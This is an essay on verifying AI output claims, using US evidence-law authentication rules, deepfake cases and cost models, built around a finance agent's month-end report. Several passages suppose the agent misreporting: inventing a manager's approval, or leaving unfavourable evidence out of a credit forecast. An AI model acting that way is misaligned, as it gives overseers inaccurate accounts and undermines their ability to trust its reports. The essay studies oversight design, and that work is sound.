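# Making AI Claims Cheap to Verify: What the Legal Rules for Authenticating Evidence Can Teach

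## Claims, overseers and the cost of checking

Verifying AI output means deciding which of its statements to rely on. A claim here is any statement in the output that is true or false and that someone may act on, such as a figure in a spreadsheet or a reading of a contract. The overseer is the person or program that decides whether to accept it. AI systems now produce claims far faster than people can check them by redoing the work, so the effort oversight takes increasingly depends on the form of each claim and what is attached to it. Courts have long faced a similar problem, since juries cannot observe the events of a case and judges do not rerun laboratory tests. The law of evidence sets out what a party must show before the court will consider a document or recording.

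Take a company that has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through other software, close its books each month. The agent runs on a model, M. It pays suppliers, assigns invoices to accounts and writes a report for the finance director. The report makes six claims:

- (a) This report came unaltered from model M.
- (b) A person approved every large payment beforehand.
- (c) The payment schedule meets all constraints, and no cheaper schedule exists.
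- (d) The supplier contract allows a 30-day delay.
- (e) The agent coded the 1,000 invoices correctly.
- (f) A named supplier will probably default this year.

The director could test claim (e) by coding the invoices again. At two minutes each, that would take 33 hours, most of a working week, and the company would have gained nothing by using the agent.

### Why overseers cannot redo the work

Software firms met this difficulty early because engineers already read one another's code before release. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Coding agents ended that advantage. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from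 January 2021 to August 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a colleague's approval) rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the reviewers seem to have maintained quality, but a queue of code awaiting review built up. Hiring will not shorten that queue quickly, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff reasonably cautions that firms that pay for analytics software are probably better disciplined than most, and that bug reports do not measure outages. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar pattern in a study of more than 100,000 developers by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI tools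 raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, a difference the researchers attributed to human steps that had not changed.

Some firms no longer require a human to read AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage warrants some caution.

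### From sudoku to forecasts

Redoing work is often the worst way to check it. The mathematician Bonato (2018) gives the example of a filled-in sudoku. Solving the puzzle may take an hour, but checking the solution only requires scanning the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes to see that each contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The checker does not need to know how the solver got there. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification.

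How much harder it is to find a solution than to check one is an open question. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient method can check, and P is the class that an efficient method can solve, as Inference's *When Existence Is Inefficient* explains. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI narrowed the gap in theory for one standard problem, 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false settings of n variables that satisfy a long list of short conditions. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass down the list. The exponential time hypothesis held that finding one takes time 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that the hypothesis is false because the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. The result changes nothing for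 a working overseer. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer's memory can hold an input larger than that.

How hard a claim is to verify can depend as much on its form as on its content. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists the soundness of a formalised proof as easy to verify and the soundness of a human-written proof as hard, though both may prove the same theorem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how large the difference can be. It runs to 17 million lines, more than anyone is going to read, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged one independent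 checker accepting the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. The certificate in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still depends on experts having vetted the statement of the hypothesis, since a program can confirm a proof of the wrong statement just as quickly. Cases like this one support Cunningham's advice to ask an AI system for a way of verifying its answer along with the answer itself.

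Claim (c) in the finance report has two parts, one easy to check and one hard. To confirm that the schedule meets all constraints, a program compares each payment with its due date and the cash available. The other part, "no cheaper schedule exists", covers every schedule the agent did not choose. With 40 invoices, each payable on any of 20 working days, there are 20^40 possible schedules, roughly 1 followed by 52 zeros. Finding a single cheaper one would refute the claim, but an overseer who searches and finds none has learned little.

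Claim (f), the forecast, has no such shortcut. The director can commission a second forecast, which costs about as much as the first and may share its mistakes, or wait until December. Waiting would not fully settle the matter either, because a forecast worded with "probably" could be sound even if the supplier survives. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this kind of case. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time and delayed feedback limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify falls into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone, where competition pushes firms to deploy it anyway. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much work falls into this zone, but a one-year credit forecast fits the description well.

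### Genuine, reliable, true

An overseer who asks whether the report is "right" is combining three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the item is genuine, meaning that it came from its supposed source and nobody has changed it. The second is whether the method is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results in similar conditions. The third is whether the claim is true.

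A digital signature might show that model M wrote the sentence about the supplier without showing whether M is any good at credit forecasts. If M's forecasts have been accurate across several hundred suppliers, the director has grounds for taking this one seriously, though it may still be wrong. A forged report can also be largely true, since the forger may have copied most of the figures correctly. M's track record bears on claim (f) only if M really produced it. Proof of origin lets an overseer apply what is known about the source, which helps more with some sources than others. Lawyers use "authentication" to mean only the question of genuineness.

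*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) shows that even a careful procedure can produce a false result. Ahuja tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services, scored most of the output against answer keys, and ran several layers of automatic checks on the figures. One key wrongly recorded a client as meeting certain statutory size tests, when the client's figures fell below every threshold. All the automatic checks passed, two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja caught the error only because one result seemed implausible.

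### What checking costs

Most organisations that check AI output at scale will do it in two stages. A routine check, usually a program, looks at every claim. The claims it cannot settle go up to a full check by someone competent to do the work. Some false claims get through, and each of these is a false acceptance. The cost is then:

**total cost = claims × (routine check + share escalated × full check) + expected loss from false acceptances**

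Suppose an agent makes 10,000 claims a day. Each gets a routine check costing $0.01, and 2% also get a full check costing $40. The routine checks cost $100 a day, and the 200 full checks cost $8,000. Fully checking every claim would cost $400,000, so the two-stage arrangement saves about 98%. Full checks account for nearly all of the remaining cost. Making routine checks free would save only $100 a day, whereas cutting the share of claims that get a full check from 2% to 1% would save $4,000. An overseer could pay ten times as much for each routine check and still save money if the better checks prevented at least 23 of the 200 full checks.

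The 2% is optimistic for current document work. Ahuja measured the share of output that a person must review to keep residual errors within 1%. For tools that gave only answers, the share was 100%, because the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. When the tools had to cite a source passage and state a confidence for each answer, it fell to 49%. When they also checked their own output, it fell to 44%, at 2.3 times the latency of the plain tools. At $40 a check, reviewing 49% would cost $196,000 a day and reviewing 44% would cost $176,000. This is one researcher's study of four models, and the error limit held on unseen cases in only 17 of 20 configurations at the 49% level and 16 of 20 at the 44% level. Still, both shares are so far above 2% that nobody should assume a low escalation rate before measuring it.

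The last term of the formula can outweigh the others. In the worked example, the company saves about $40 on each of the 9,800 claims a day that it doesn't fully check. If a false acceptance costs $10,000 on average, and full checks catch every error, the saving is gone once 40 of those claims are false, an error rate of 0.4%. At Ahuja's 1% limit, the company would accept 100 false claims a day and lose $1 million, more than it would have spent on fully checking every claim.

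Better accuracy does not necessarily shrink this term, because volume tends to rise with accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models what happens after a check finds an error, which the formula leaves out. In the model, a worker hands a task to an AI system, spends effort s checking the result, and redoes the task if they find a mistake. In one version, the chance of catching a mistake is 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking, so each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance than the one before. In the paper's illustration, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Catching every mistake would raise the success rate of delegation from 65% with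 no checking to about 91%, because the worker would redo the failed 35% and get three quarters of it right.

More troublingly, a worker acting rationally may check too little, because the worker bears the effort of checking while the institution often loses more than the worker when an error gets through. A small difference in skill can lead one worker to verify the output and another to pass it on unchecked. Making each check easier therefore reduces the effort spent on checking and also leads some workers who had stopped checking to start again.

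The author of an argument structures it once, but everyone who later needs to verify it must reconstruct it, as *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes about scientific papers. The same holds for the finance report if an auditor and two lenders read it after the director. Making a claim easy to check is worth the agent's extra effort when the total time it saves the four readers outweighs that effort.

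### The courtroom, and O'Keefe's parallel

A trial splits the overseer's job among several people. The proponent offers an item of evidence, and the opponent is the party it is offered against. The judge decides whether the jury may consider the item. The jury decides the facts, or the judge does in a trial without one. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern this process. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it, and to be relevant an item need only make a fact that matters to the case somewhat more or less probable. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value. In the finance example, the agent is the proponent and the director is both judge and jury. There is no opponent unless the company appoints one.

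In the forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, Cullen O'Keefe connects AI oversight to this body of law. The post is about debate, a proposal for training AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. O'Keefe observes that evidence law also structures high-stakes arguments for human judges, and that many of its exclusions exist because fact-finders are fallible. For instance, the rules limit out-of-court statements and restrict the use of a person's character to prove what that person did on a given occasion. O'Keefe suggests that developers could draw on this experience to identify kinds of argument that are likely to mislead and to set rules for the debates. They might train the systems not to make such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

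One commenter doubted that the rules evolved towards finding the truth rather than towards whatever else the legal system needs, and added that the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that truth-seeking is the rules' stated goal and explains most of what they contain, including the low bar for relevance and most of the exceptions to it. On this account, other parts of the legal system mostly handle other goals. Time limits on lawsuits provide finality, and the standard of proof for crimes reflects the reluctance to punish the innocent. O'Keefe conceded that some rules of evidence work against truth, such as the privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers, but said that courts read such privileges narrowly for that reason.

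The reply is persuasive about the rules' purpose, but it does not answer the commenter's other point. Rule-makers who aim at truth can still misjudge what misleads a jury, and O'Keefe offers no data on whether the exclusions make verdicts more accurate. Legal scholars also still disagree about what makes evidence good. *Safety vs. Sensitivity* (2018) argues that it depends on how easily a court's finding could be false, while others ask whether the court would have made the same finding even if it were false. A comment drafted for the Alignment Newsletter called O'Keefe's idea sensible but warned that rules specialised to questions of guilt may not carry over to AI debate.

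O'Keefe's post draws a parallel with the rules that keep misleading arguments away from a jury. It does not discuss authentication, the proof that an item is what its proponent says it is. Extending the parallel to authentication requires a further inference, and the age of the rules is not enough to support it. Each legal device is worth borrowing only if it would let an overseer safely leave something unchecked.

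## How much proof a court asks for, and who may demand more

US federal courts require little proof that most exhibits are genuine when a party first offers them. Before the jury may consider an email, photograph or recording, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is genuine (quoted in Capra 2024). That party need not convince the judge that it is genuine. If a witness testifies that this is the email she received on 3 March, the email normally passes the test, and anyone who thinks it is forged has to say why.

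### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Rule 104 divides the work between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge alone settles some preliminary questions, such as whether a witness qualifies as an expert or whether a privilege covers a document. The proponent must show that the necessary fact is more likely than not true, a standard lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Authenticity normally falls under the looser standard in Rule 104(b), where the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, traces the two standards to Supreme Court decisions of 1987 and 1988.

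Suppose a judge thinks a voicemail is 30% likely to be genuine, but accepts that sensible people could hear the same testimony and put the figure at 60%. The judge would exclude the voicemail under Rule 104(a) but admit it under Rule 104(b). The opponent could then still argue that it is fake, and the jury would decide whether it is genuine.

Some courts have confused the two standards. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, recommended publishing amendments that would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and simplify Rule 104(b). Rule 901(a) states its own standard, so the amendments would leave the low standard for authenticity unchanged.

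### Ways to show that an item is genuine

Rule 901(b) lists examples of evidence that meets the standard. Its drafters were thinking of letters and photographs, so the equivalents given here for AI output are inferences from how each method works in court. In the finance example, these equivalents bear on claim (a), that the report came unaltered from model M.

The simplest method, in Rule 901(b)(1), is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describe *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia in which one party said a recorded phone call was a deepfake, a realistic AI-fabricated recording or image. The court held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the speaker's voice. For the finance report, the witness could be the engineer who ran the month-end job and watched the report arrive from M. An engineer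 who found the file in a shared folder the next morning knows much less. Rule 901(b)(2) lets someone familiar with a person's handwriting identify it. A director who has read two years of M's reports might recognise their format in the same way, but another model could easily copy it.

Under Rule 901(b)(3), an expert or the jury compares the disputed item with a specimen already shown to be genuine. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a 2025 housing dispute, a California judge compared the plaintiffs' two videos of a supposed witness with an authentic video of the same person. The accent, pauses and gestures differed, and the mouth movements did not match the words. An overseer can make a better comparison if the model's provider kept a copy of the report. A program can compare the two files in a fraction of a second by checking their hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes.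 Without a stored copy, the overseer could run M again on the same inputs, but models often word an answer differently each time, so a mismatch proves little.

Rule 901(b)(4) covers distinctive characteristics, meaning an item's appearance and contents taken together with the circumstances. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, reports an Iowa Supreme Court decision, *State v. Amyda*, that relied on them. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video, but in October 2026 the court held that her testimony was enough. In the finance report, the ledger codes and invoice numbers serve the same purpose as the tattoo, because only a process with access to the company's accounts would have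 them.

Eight months earlier, in a family court case called *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court had ruled the other way on similar evidence, by four votes to three. The videos showed furniture that really was in the room. The majority thought this proved little, because people who make deepfakes usually start from real footage, and a party with technical skills had had custody of the videos. The same reasoning applies to the finance report. An employee who wanted to slip a false figure past the director would start from the real report and change one line. The ledger codes would all be right, but they would show only that whoever produced the file had access to the ledger.

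The last relevant method is evidence about a process or system, under Rule 901(b)(9). For the agent, this would be a description of the software that produces the report and some proof that its results are accurate. Such evidence addresses the report's reliability as well as its origin.

### Why so little checking is enough

Courts can accept these methods, even though none would settle a determined dispute, because such disputes are rare. The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that if every disputed voicemail or screenshot needed a forensic investigation, the system could slow drastically and parties who could not afford experts would be at a disadvantage.

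*DeMissie v. Ford*, a federal case from Nevada, illustrates the work it can take to answer a claim that video was altered. The plaintiff, who was suing a casino after a clash with its security staff, alleged that someone had inserted speech into the casino's surveillance video, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. In response, the police supplied a declaration from a systems administrator, the casino supplied a report from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage. The plaintiff offered only personal belief to counter the declarations.

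The proponent's first showing corresponds to the routine check in the formula for two-stage checking, and a contested item gets a full check. Courts keep the share of contested items small by leaving it to the opponent to object and expecting reasons for the objection. Penalties also help. In *Mendones*, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' entire case for submitting deepfakes, which gives other litigants a strong reason not to do the same.

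### A higher bar for suspected fakes

Deepfakes strain this arrangement because they can deceive the very witnesses on whom it relies. Since 2023 the committee has been working on a new Rule 901(c), and Furman sets out the draft as it stood in May 2026. It has two steps:

1. The opponent must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the item, wholly or partly.
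2. If the opponent does so, the judge admits the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step replaces the Rule 104(b) standard with the Rule 104(a) standard, so a judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced must exclude the item. The opponent must also give reasonable pretrial notice of any evidence of fabrication, unless the court orders otherwise. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, considered a fixed deadline such as 30 days but expected exceptions to become the norm, because signs of fabrication can turn up at any time.

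Testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step because, according to the committee's draft note, such a person may sincerely believe a fake is genuine. In *Burnley*, testimony from the witness who recognised the voice satisfied the existing rule. Under the draft, it would probably not have been enough if the other side had first produced evidence of fabrication.

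In September 2026, the reporter proposed a list of eight kinds of fact that would count as such evidence, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). The list includes inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the chain of custody and the proponent's known use of generative AI. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. The proponent would respond with similar material. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a closely related proposal by Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, under which the proponent could offer corroborating information, metadata, custody records or expert testimony. An overseer who suspects that someone altered an AI report would need the same kinds of records, and could not create them later.

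The law professor Edward Cheng argues that courts need no new rule. He reasons that if convincing fakes become easy to make, jurors will learn to trust a recording only as much as they trust the person who presents it, and that the existing rules can accommodate this. The reporter replied that jurors would be fooled for a long time while they learned, and that general distrust of recordings would not help anyone tell a fake from a genuine one.

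The reporter also identified a gap that Cheng's argument does not address. Under the current rule, an opponent with good evidence that an item is fake cannot keep it out if a reasonable juror could still believe the proponent's witness. This did not come up in *Amyda*, because the defendant offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. Closing the gap helps only if judges are better than jurors at spotting fakes. The reporter thinks they are because they see many cases, but offers no data. The judge in *Mendones* caught what the reporter called "one of the worst deepfakes ever", but remained suspicious of other exhibits and said the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to examine them.

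### Fifteen judges and a stalled draft

To learn whether the problem was common enough to justify a rule, the committee asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, to survey judges. The survey ran for two weeks in January 2026, and 931 judges, or 45%, responded. Fifteen said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio item as a deepfake during 2024 and 2025. Ten of them had seen one such challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28.

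Among judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing from the challenger, and 55% wanted the rules amended. Five of the fifteen judges who had faced one wanted an amendment, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

The survey counted challenges, which are a poor guide to the number of fakes, because some challenges may be baseless and the count misses any fake that nobody questioned. The researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges mentioned, and one of those concerned a zoomed-in clip rather than a fabrication. In another, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the indicted person's case dismissed without explanation on the docket, and the details emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant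 for obstruction of justice. As Brinsa notes, nobody has established that generative AI made the material. Even so, it shows that false evidence can lead to an indictment, and the case can end, without any ruling on whether the evidence is genuine. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Erica Yew, a state judge in California, told NBC News that AI-altered evidence is probably much more common than public reports suggest, and she knew of no central place where courts could record it.

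The committee took the low count as a reason to wait. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported in May that the committee had put off action and would organise a symposium of litigators and technologists. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice urged the committee to use the symposium to ask whether the draft was needed at all.

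The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, did not expect that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. She added that no universal check exists because each company runs its own watermarking system. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported these warnings alongside the count of fifteen judges. They are predictions from companies that make the generators, but both speakers also work on labelling AI media and had little to gain by admitting that detection fails.

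Despite the warnings, the draft remains a working text that the committee has not approved. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, citing burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The reporter had calculated that even a draft published for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so a year's delay means December 2029 at the earliest. Ontario may have rules sooner. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules covering deepfakes and expected to have the text in November.

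### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a dishonest party can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. Mitchell gives the example of *Huang v. Tesla*, in which the plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. The court criticised the refusal because the same argument would let any celebrity disown any recording.

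The committee's main answer is the first step of the draft rule, under which an opponent cannot get an inquiry merely by saying that the item could be a deepfake. For attempts to spread doubt in front of the jury, the draft note relies on powers that judges already have. Rule 403 lets them exclude general evidence that nothing can be trusted. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message. Judges can also stop lawyers from making arguments that have no basis in the evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had told the jury, without any support, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

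Judges do not always use these powers. The defendant in *Amyda* argued at trial, without evidence, that the video was fake. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 wiretap case in California, the court refused to order an inspection of the recording equipment but left the defendant free to argue fabrication to the jury. Judges also have to avoid ignoring a well-founded challenge. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance on such claims. Under that guidance, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it just because the technology exists or dismissing it without consideration.

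The same temptation arises inside a company. A manager who approved a large payment that turned out to be a mistake can say that the agent invented the approval, which sounds plausible because agents do sometimes invent things. If the director accepts this excuse without a specific reason, claim (b) becomes worthless, because anyone named in the approval record can disown it whenever a payment goes wrong. If the director never accepts it, a manager whose approval the agent really did invent takes the blame. The director can avoid both problems by requiring the manager to point to something concrete, such as having been on a flight at the recorded time.

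### When nobody objects

Courts can set a low bar for authenticating evidence because the opponent also examines it. The opponent usually wants to find a flaw, knows something about the events and receives the exhibits in advance. The jury then hears both sides before it decides what to believe. Neither the committee nor its critics discuss the oversight of AI systems, so applying the rule there is an inference. The inference is doubtful here because the finance director may be the only person who reads the agent's report before money moves. A director who sets the same low bar, with no opponent to look for flaws, will accept almost every report, including the false ones.

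Courts are also vulnerable to false evidence when the opposing party is absent. The grand jury that issues a federal indictment hears only the prosecution's side, and the informant's false evidence succeeded at that stage. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana described to NBC News a hypothetical case in which his wife uses cheap software to clone his voice, records a threatening message and takes it to a courthouse to ask for a restraining order. He said judges would sign the order "every single time".

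A company can appoint a substitute opponent, and the cheapest is a second AI model. The model can read every claim, but it should have the ledger and the contracts as well as the report, because fakes and errors often look fine on their own. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, showed three leading chatbots 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora generator after removing the watermarks. The chatbots failed to identify them as AI-generated between 78% and 95% of the time, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT missed 92.5%. Newer models may do better, but a checker that sees only the finished item still lacks most of the evidence on the reporter's list.

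A second model also faces no penalty for objecting too often. With 10,000 claims a day and full checks at $40 each, a model that objected to 5% of claims would trigger 500 full checks and cost $20,000 a day. A possible remedy, modeled on the first step of draft Rule 901(c), is to ignore any objection that does not cite evidence. For example, the model would have to write "invoice 412 is for office rent, but the agent coded it as travel," which a clerk could confirm in a minute, rather than just "invoice 412 may be miscoded."

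Random audits can catch errors that nobody suspected. An auditor who fully checks a random sample of invoices can also estimate how common errors are, which the judges' survey could not do for deepfakes. But audits are weak against rare, expensive errors. If one invoice in 1,000 has a ruinous mistake and the auditor checks 20, the chance of finding it is 2%.

The closest match to a courtroom opponent is a person whom the claim affects. If the agent delays a payment, claiming that the contract allows 30 days, the supplier has good reason to check its own copy. The company would have to tell the supplier why the payment is late, much as the draft rule requires notice, so that the supplier has something specific to dispute. But affected parties complain only about errors that hurt them. A supplier will quickly report an underpayment but may say nothing about being paid twice, so an audit that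 concentrates on overpayments would add more than one that treats all payments alike.

Claim (f) is that a named supplier will probably default. The supplier would gladly contest this forecast, but the company is unlikely to share it with them. When only one side attends a hearing, the American Bar Association's model rules require that side's lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts, including the unfavourable ones. The director could likewise require the agent to list the evidence that the supplier is solvent alongside the signs of trouble. A lawyer who hides facts risks losing the right to practise, but the agent faces no such penalty, so the director would still have to investigate a few forecasts in full to learn what the agent tends to leave out.

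## Self-authenticating evidence and signed AI outputs

Rule 902 exempts fourteen categories of evidence from even the modest showing that Rule 901 requires. Courts accept this evidence as genuine without outside testimony, which lawyers call self-authentication. For example, a party offering a birth certificate with a state seal doesn't need testimony from the clerk who issued it. An overseer with thousands of AI outputs to check would like a similar list, since anything on it would take almost no work to authenticate. Whether signed AI outputs belong on such a list depends on what makes it safe to accept the existing categories.

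### Why these items need no witness

The committee notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 902* say that policy explains some of the categories, but that most are there because practical considerations make forgery very unlikely. The rule does not group them. Sorted by the reason for trusting them, they look like this:

| Reason for trust | Categories, with their numbers in Rule 902 |
|---|---|
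| A public issuer whose mark is hard to forge | Sealed and signed public documents (1); signed documents without a seal, if a sealed officer vouches for the signer (2); foreign public documents (3); certified copies of public records (4); official publications (5) |
| Ordinary commercial practice | Newspapers and periodicals (6); trade labels (7); cheques and other commercial paper (9) |
| A responsible person's certification | Documents acknowledged before a notary (8); domestic and foreign business records (11, 12) |
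| A certified technical process | Records from an electronic system (13); copies of digital data (14) |
| Another federal statute | Anything Congress has declared presumptively genuine, such as the signature on a tax return (10) |

The drafters trusted government seals because forging one is a crime and detection is "fairly easy and certain". A bare signature is easier to fake, so if a document has no seal, a second officer who has one must certify the first officer's signature and position. For foreign documents, the rule allows a chain of certificates in which each official vouches for the previous one, typically ending with a US diplomat.

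The committee accepted trade labels without certification because trademark infringement carries serious penalties and companies work hard to make the public rely on their brands. Some earlier courts had accepted the label on a Baby Ruth bar for this reason, though others had refused to accept Green Giant and Campbell's labels. For newspapers, the 1972 note says little more than that forgery is unlikely. Deepfakes have made that judgement less sound. Furman names newspapers and publications as the self-authenticating items that deepfakes most obviously threaten, and draft Rule 901(c) would also apply to Rule 902.

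Business records joined the list in 2000. Before then, someone from the company generally had to testify about how it kept them. Rule 902(11) lets the custodian sign a declaration instead, stating that a person with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the events and that the company made such records routinely. The party offering the record must give the other side written notice and let them inspect the record and the declaration. Rule 902(12) extends this to foreign records in civil cases, if a false declaration is punishable as a crime in the country where it is signed.

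The two technical categories were added in 2017 to spare parties the expense of authentication witnesses. The committee had found that parties often paid to bring in such a witness, only for the other side to concede authenticity or leave the testimony unchallenged. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that this certificate follows the form of a Rule 902(11) certificate but does not require the business-records foundation. Under Rule 902(14), the person certifies that a copy has the same hash as the original. A certificate must contain the information the signer would have had to give in testimony, according to the notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. States are adopting similar rules, most recently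 in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026).

In every category, the opponent may still dispute that the item is genuine or object to it on other grounds. In an example from the 2017 notes, a certificate establishes that a spreadsheet came from the computer, but the opponent can still argue that its figures are unreliable. Self-authentication therefore removes only the proponent's opening step, and it depends on the opponent having the time and information to object. According to the notes, challenging electronic evidence may require a forensic expert, which affects how much notice is fair.

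### Adding tribal records to the list

A current proposal shows how the committee decides whether a new category is safe. Federal courts can try certain crimes on tribal land only if the defendant or the victim is legally an Indian, and prosecutors often prove this with a tribe's enrolment records. Rule 902(1) covers the seals of every state, territory and town, and of the former Panama Canal Zone, but not tribal seals. Prosecutors therefore need a witness from the tribe or a certificate under Rule 902(11) to authenticate the records.

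Parties sometimes provide a certificate too late for the other side to check the record. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describe *United States v. Wood*, in which the government handed over its certificate after jury selection. The tribal record bore three different dates, and someone had added the enrolment date by hand to a typed form. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 2024 because the defence had no fair chance to investigate these oddities.

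The Justice Department wants tribes added to Rule 902(1). In *Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 902* (2025), the Federal Public Defender for the District of Nevada objected, citing the committee's own rationale that seals deserve trust because forgery is easy to detect and punish. The letter argued that the committee should ask whether this holds for tribal seals. Freedom-of-information law does not cover tribal records, and tribes' sovereign immunity may block a subpoena. Tribes cannot prosecute non-Indian forgers, and federal forgery charges can require proof of intent to defraud the United States. Record-keeping also varies widely among the 574 recognised tribes, and the letter said some cannot afford filing cabinets.

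The department replied that the drafters never required open records and that the defenders had no evidence of tribes forging records or tolerating forgery. One law centre pointed out that the rule already covers Monowi, Nebraska, a village with one resident. The department added that defendants probably know whether they are enrolled in a tribe, but this argument is weaker when the victim's status is in question. Jami Johnson, an assistant federal defender, noted that a non-Indian defendant may know nothing about the victim's enrolment and have no way to obtain the records. Liesa Richter, the committee's consultant, found that under the amendment a single sealed document could sometimes prove an element of the crime, without advance notice or a current official for the defence to question.

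The committee saw no reason to treat tribes differently from the other governments listed, so it voted 8–1 for publication, with the defenders' representative dissenting. The comment period runs until 15 February 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The department has the better argument on consistency, since nobody asked whether Monowi's seal is hard to forge. But for a category with no track record, the defenders are right to ask how anyone would discover a forgery and what would happen to the forger. Those questions apply equally to claim (a), that the finance report came unaltered from model M.

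### Signing the report

A digital signature is the easiest way to support claim (a). M's provider keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. When M finishes the report, the provider's server computes the file's hash and signs it with the secret key. The director's software computes the hash again from the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits, which it won't if anyone has changed a digit. Signing adds a few dozen bytes and takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond, which is trivial next to the computation needed to run the model.

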